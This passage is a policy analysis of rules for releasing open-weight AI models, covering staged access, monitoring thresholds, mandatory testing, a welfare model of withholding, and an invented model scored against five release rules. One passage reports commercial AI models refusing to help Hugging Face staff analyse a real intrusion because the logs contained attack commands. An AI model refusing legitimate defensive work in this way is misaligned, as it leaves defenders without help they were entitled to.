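Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of access instead of a single cut-off. AI safety institutes such as Britain's AISI would set the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Developers could still publish most models. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would give the weights only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open access.

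A single leak would defeat verified access. A sandbox avoids that risk, but its users depend on somebody else's computers. The institutes also have different priorities, so they might set different thresholds.

The US company Thinking Machines has tried a similar approach with its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes stages that start with monitored access for a limited group and may end with publication of the weights. In one intermediate stage, customers fine-tune a model on the company's computers, so the company can watch for misuse and cut off access.

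Before publishing Inkling, the company had four outside organisations test it. It also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to open models that people could already download. It therefore concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

This was a fairly easy case because neither model was among the most capable. Thinking Machines promises to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, but it hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious triggers for open models than for closed ones.

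### Monitoring first, restrictions later

In 2024 NTIA decided that there was too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. In its *Recommendations*, it asked the federal government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act once the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. For each risk, officials would choose an early indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses, ranging from controls on physical materials to a licence requirement or a ban on publishing the weights.

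NTIA's most useful idea was the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials would watch the closed models and decide what to do before the open ones caught up.

Little came of the plan in Washington. NTIA had written it under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models. AISI now puts the runway for hacking at four to seven months, but AISI is a British body. The federal review framework of August 2026 exempts American open models, though *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

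NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. That is a serious weakness in a plan that gives officials only a few months to act.

### An antitrust exemption in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) comes closest to proposing a duty to publish open weights. The leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The think tank would limit this safe harbour to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

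The institute argues that many developers build on Chinese models because American open releases are irregular and hard to plan around. Its proposal would also give companies a reason to accept outside evaluation without requiring every developer to get a licence. But the evaluators would still need a threshold, and they would face pressure to pass a model that customers expected by a certain date. A company that didn't want the antitrust protection could continue to publish models without evaluation.

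### Mandatory testing and its critics

Third Way, another think tank, wants a mandatory review before any company releases a frontier model in the United States. The amount of training and the model's capabilities would determine which models counted as frontier. This review would act as a licence, so it would need the deadlines and court review that First Amendment cases require.

Anthropic takes a similar position. In July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would exempt less capable models made by startups and universities. The tests would show whether a particular open model was more dangerous and whether its developer could reduce the risk.

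David Sacks and other critics worry that such rules would protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic would benefit if the release of free rival models were delayed. But it proposes the same tests for its own models, so the objection is weaker than it would be against a rule that applied only to open models.

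Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* opposes making Washington "the national software-release office". It argues that the summer's security incidents call for better containment by the developers who control closed systems, not a federal review of every downloadable model. Truth on the Market would rather have companies police access to their own models, and adds that using the president's emergency economic powers to ban a free model file would run into an exemption for informational materials.

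A release licence is meant to address attackers who run published weights privately. Monitoring accounts can catch someone distilling a closed model, but it can't detect these attackers.

For biological weapons, the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard constraints are expertise, laboratory access, materials and the screening of DNA orders, and that closed models can supply much of the same text. Active Site's trial gives this some support. The argument is much less convincing for hacking, because an attacker with a capable model and a computer needs no laboratory or materials.

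The industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) accepts that developers lose control of released weights, but it opposes a ban on release because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. Both sides are predicting whether attackers or defenders would gain more from open weights.

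### A welfare model of withholding

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this dispute into a calculation. The model adds up the benefits of a release policy and subtracts the harms, giving less weight to later years. It then subtracts a one-time loss for consequences that nobody can reverse. It compares four policies:

- controlled access through the developer's service
- early access for selected defenders, followed by publication
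- immediate publication with removable safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

Three groups respond to these policies. Sophisticated attackers can steal a model, distil it or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some have few resources. The main variables are how quickly sophisticated attackers and defenders find substitutes, how useful the model is to each, how many defenders a policy reaches, and how much opportunistic misuse it allows. Other variables include benefits such as privacy and competition, and how much removable safeguards deter casual misuse or hinder defensive work.

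Commey assumes that a group without a substitute has the same chance of finding one at every moment. If λ is the group's yearly rate of finding a substitute, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate publication therefore raises the group's expected capability at that time by

added capability = q × e^(−λt),

where q is the model's usefulness to the group.

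The paper's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to both, with q = 1, publication adds 0.39 to the sophisticated attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. The attackers gain less because more of them would have found a substitute without publication. Opportunistic attackers seldom look for substitutes, so they gain almost the full 1.

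The main result is that withholding an AI model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. Even then, publication may be worse than withholding, because it may also help many opportunistic attackers and cause irreversible losses. In a simplified version of the formal model, publication can become better than controlled access once sophisticated attackers find substitutes fast enough, but it never does if opportunistic misuse is severe.

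Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion shows how controls can slow defenders down. Its staff first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This was one incident, though, and nobody has measured how often commercial models refuse such work.

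Early access for defenders helps only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If μ is the defenders' yearly rate of deploying protections, λ is the attackers' rate of finding substitutes and τ is the length of the head start in years, then

chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With the paper's illustrative values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time, and a one-month head start about 18 percent. With slower defenders (μ = 0.5) and faster attackers (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

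Commey also calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. The inputs are assumptions rather than measurements, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases when the inputs varied over a narrow range and in 32.3 percent when they varied over a wide one. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

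Two equally capable models can deserve different release decisions if an equivalent of one will be available much sooner. Suppose two models get the same hacking score, but a foreign company is about to publish an equivalent of the first, while nobody is likely to match the second for two years. Withholding the first would delay almost nobody, while withholding the second would delay both attackers and defenders for much longer.

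A model's size can matter too, because it affects who can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, while gpt-oss-120b runs on one. If the two were equally capable, publishing the smaller model would help many more opportunistic attackers and many more small organisations that need to defend themselves. Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule" because a rule based only on test scores would treat the two models alike.

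### One invented model under five rules

The figures in this example are invented, except that the two compute limits use numbers from existing laws. A developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The model scores 40 on a hacking test, and the best published model scores 32. The developer has filtered dangerous biology out of the training text, but a skilled team could restore that knowledge for $5,000.

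Suppose a model must pass all five rules to be published. The fifth rule counts any ability that someone could restore for less than $100,000, and the restored biology knowledge would exceed the rule's limit.

| Rule (invented) | Comparison | Result | Change that would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 10^25 training operations | 1.2 times the limit | Barred | About a sixth less training |
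| No more than 10^26 training operations | 12 percent of the limit | Allowed | More than 8.3 times as much training |
| A hacking score below 50 | 10 points under | Allowed | Testers getting 10 more points out of the model |
| No more than 5 points above the best published model | 3 points over the limit of 37 | Barred | Somebody else publishing a model that scores 35 |
| Count abilities restorable for under $100,000 | Restorable for $5,000 | Barred | A restoration cost of $100,000 or more |

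Three rules bar the model and two allow it, but a majority vote would mean little because the rules control different things.

Both compute rules restrict models by the scale of their training and differ only in the threshold. The 10^25 rule covers many more developers, so it is more likely to bar harmless models, such as a large model that is good at translation and poor at hacking. The 10^26 rule would bar fewer harmless models, but also fewer dangerous ones. Both would allow an efficiently trained model that used 9 × 10^24 operations and scored 60 on the hacking test.

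The two rules based on hacking scores give different results because one limits the total ability of a published model and the other limits how much a release adds. The limit of 50 allows a jump from 32 to 40, even if those eight points let attackers do something new. It also ignores foreign availability, so if a foreign company published a model that scored 55, the rule would still bar an American model that scored 51 and added nothing to what attackers could already download.

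The five-point rule avoids that mistake, but it can bar a model one day and allow the identical file the next because somebody else has published a model that scores 35. It also lets small increases add up. Developers could publish models scoring 37, 42, 47 and 52 in turn, and each would comply, even though the last is above the absolute limit of 50.

The fifth rule covers what a competent outsider could turn the model into, while the two hacking rules cover only its current score. It is also the only rule that covers biology. A model could pass the other four and still be dangerous to release if the restored knowledge would help someone make a pathogen.

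But the fifth rule can also bar a model needlessly. It tests only cost, whereas ATF's "readily" factors include expertise, so a model could fail because of knowledge that very few people can restore. If another published model already has the same knowledge, barring this one protects nobody. The $100,000 limit also gives developers little reason to improve their filters. A filter that raised the cost of restoring the knowledge from $500 to $90,000 would stop many attackers, but the model would still fail.

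The rule can also allow a release that it should block. If testers tried only an expensive method and estimated the cost at $150,000, the developer could publish the model, and someone might later find a way to do the same thing for $2,000.

A regulator could combine the five rules, but how it did so would determine which errors became more common. If failing any one rule barred a model, more harmless models would stay unpublished. If a model had to fail all five to be barred, the invented model would be allowed, and so would many dangerous ones. The developer can't solve this by releasing only the abilities that pass, because the hacking skill and the recoverable biology knowledge are in the same file.
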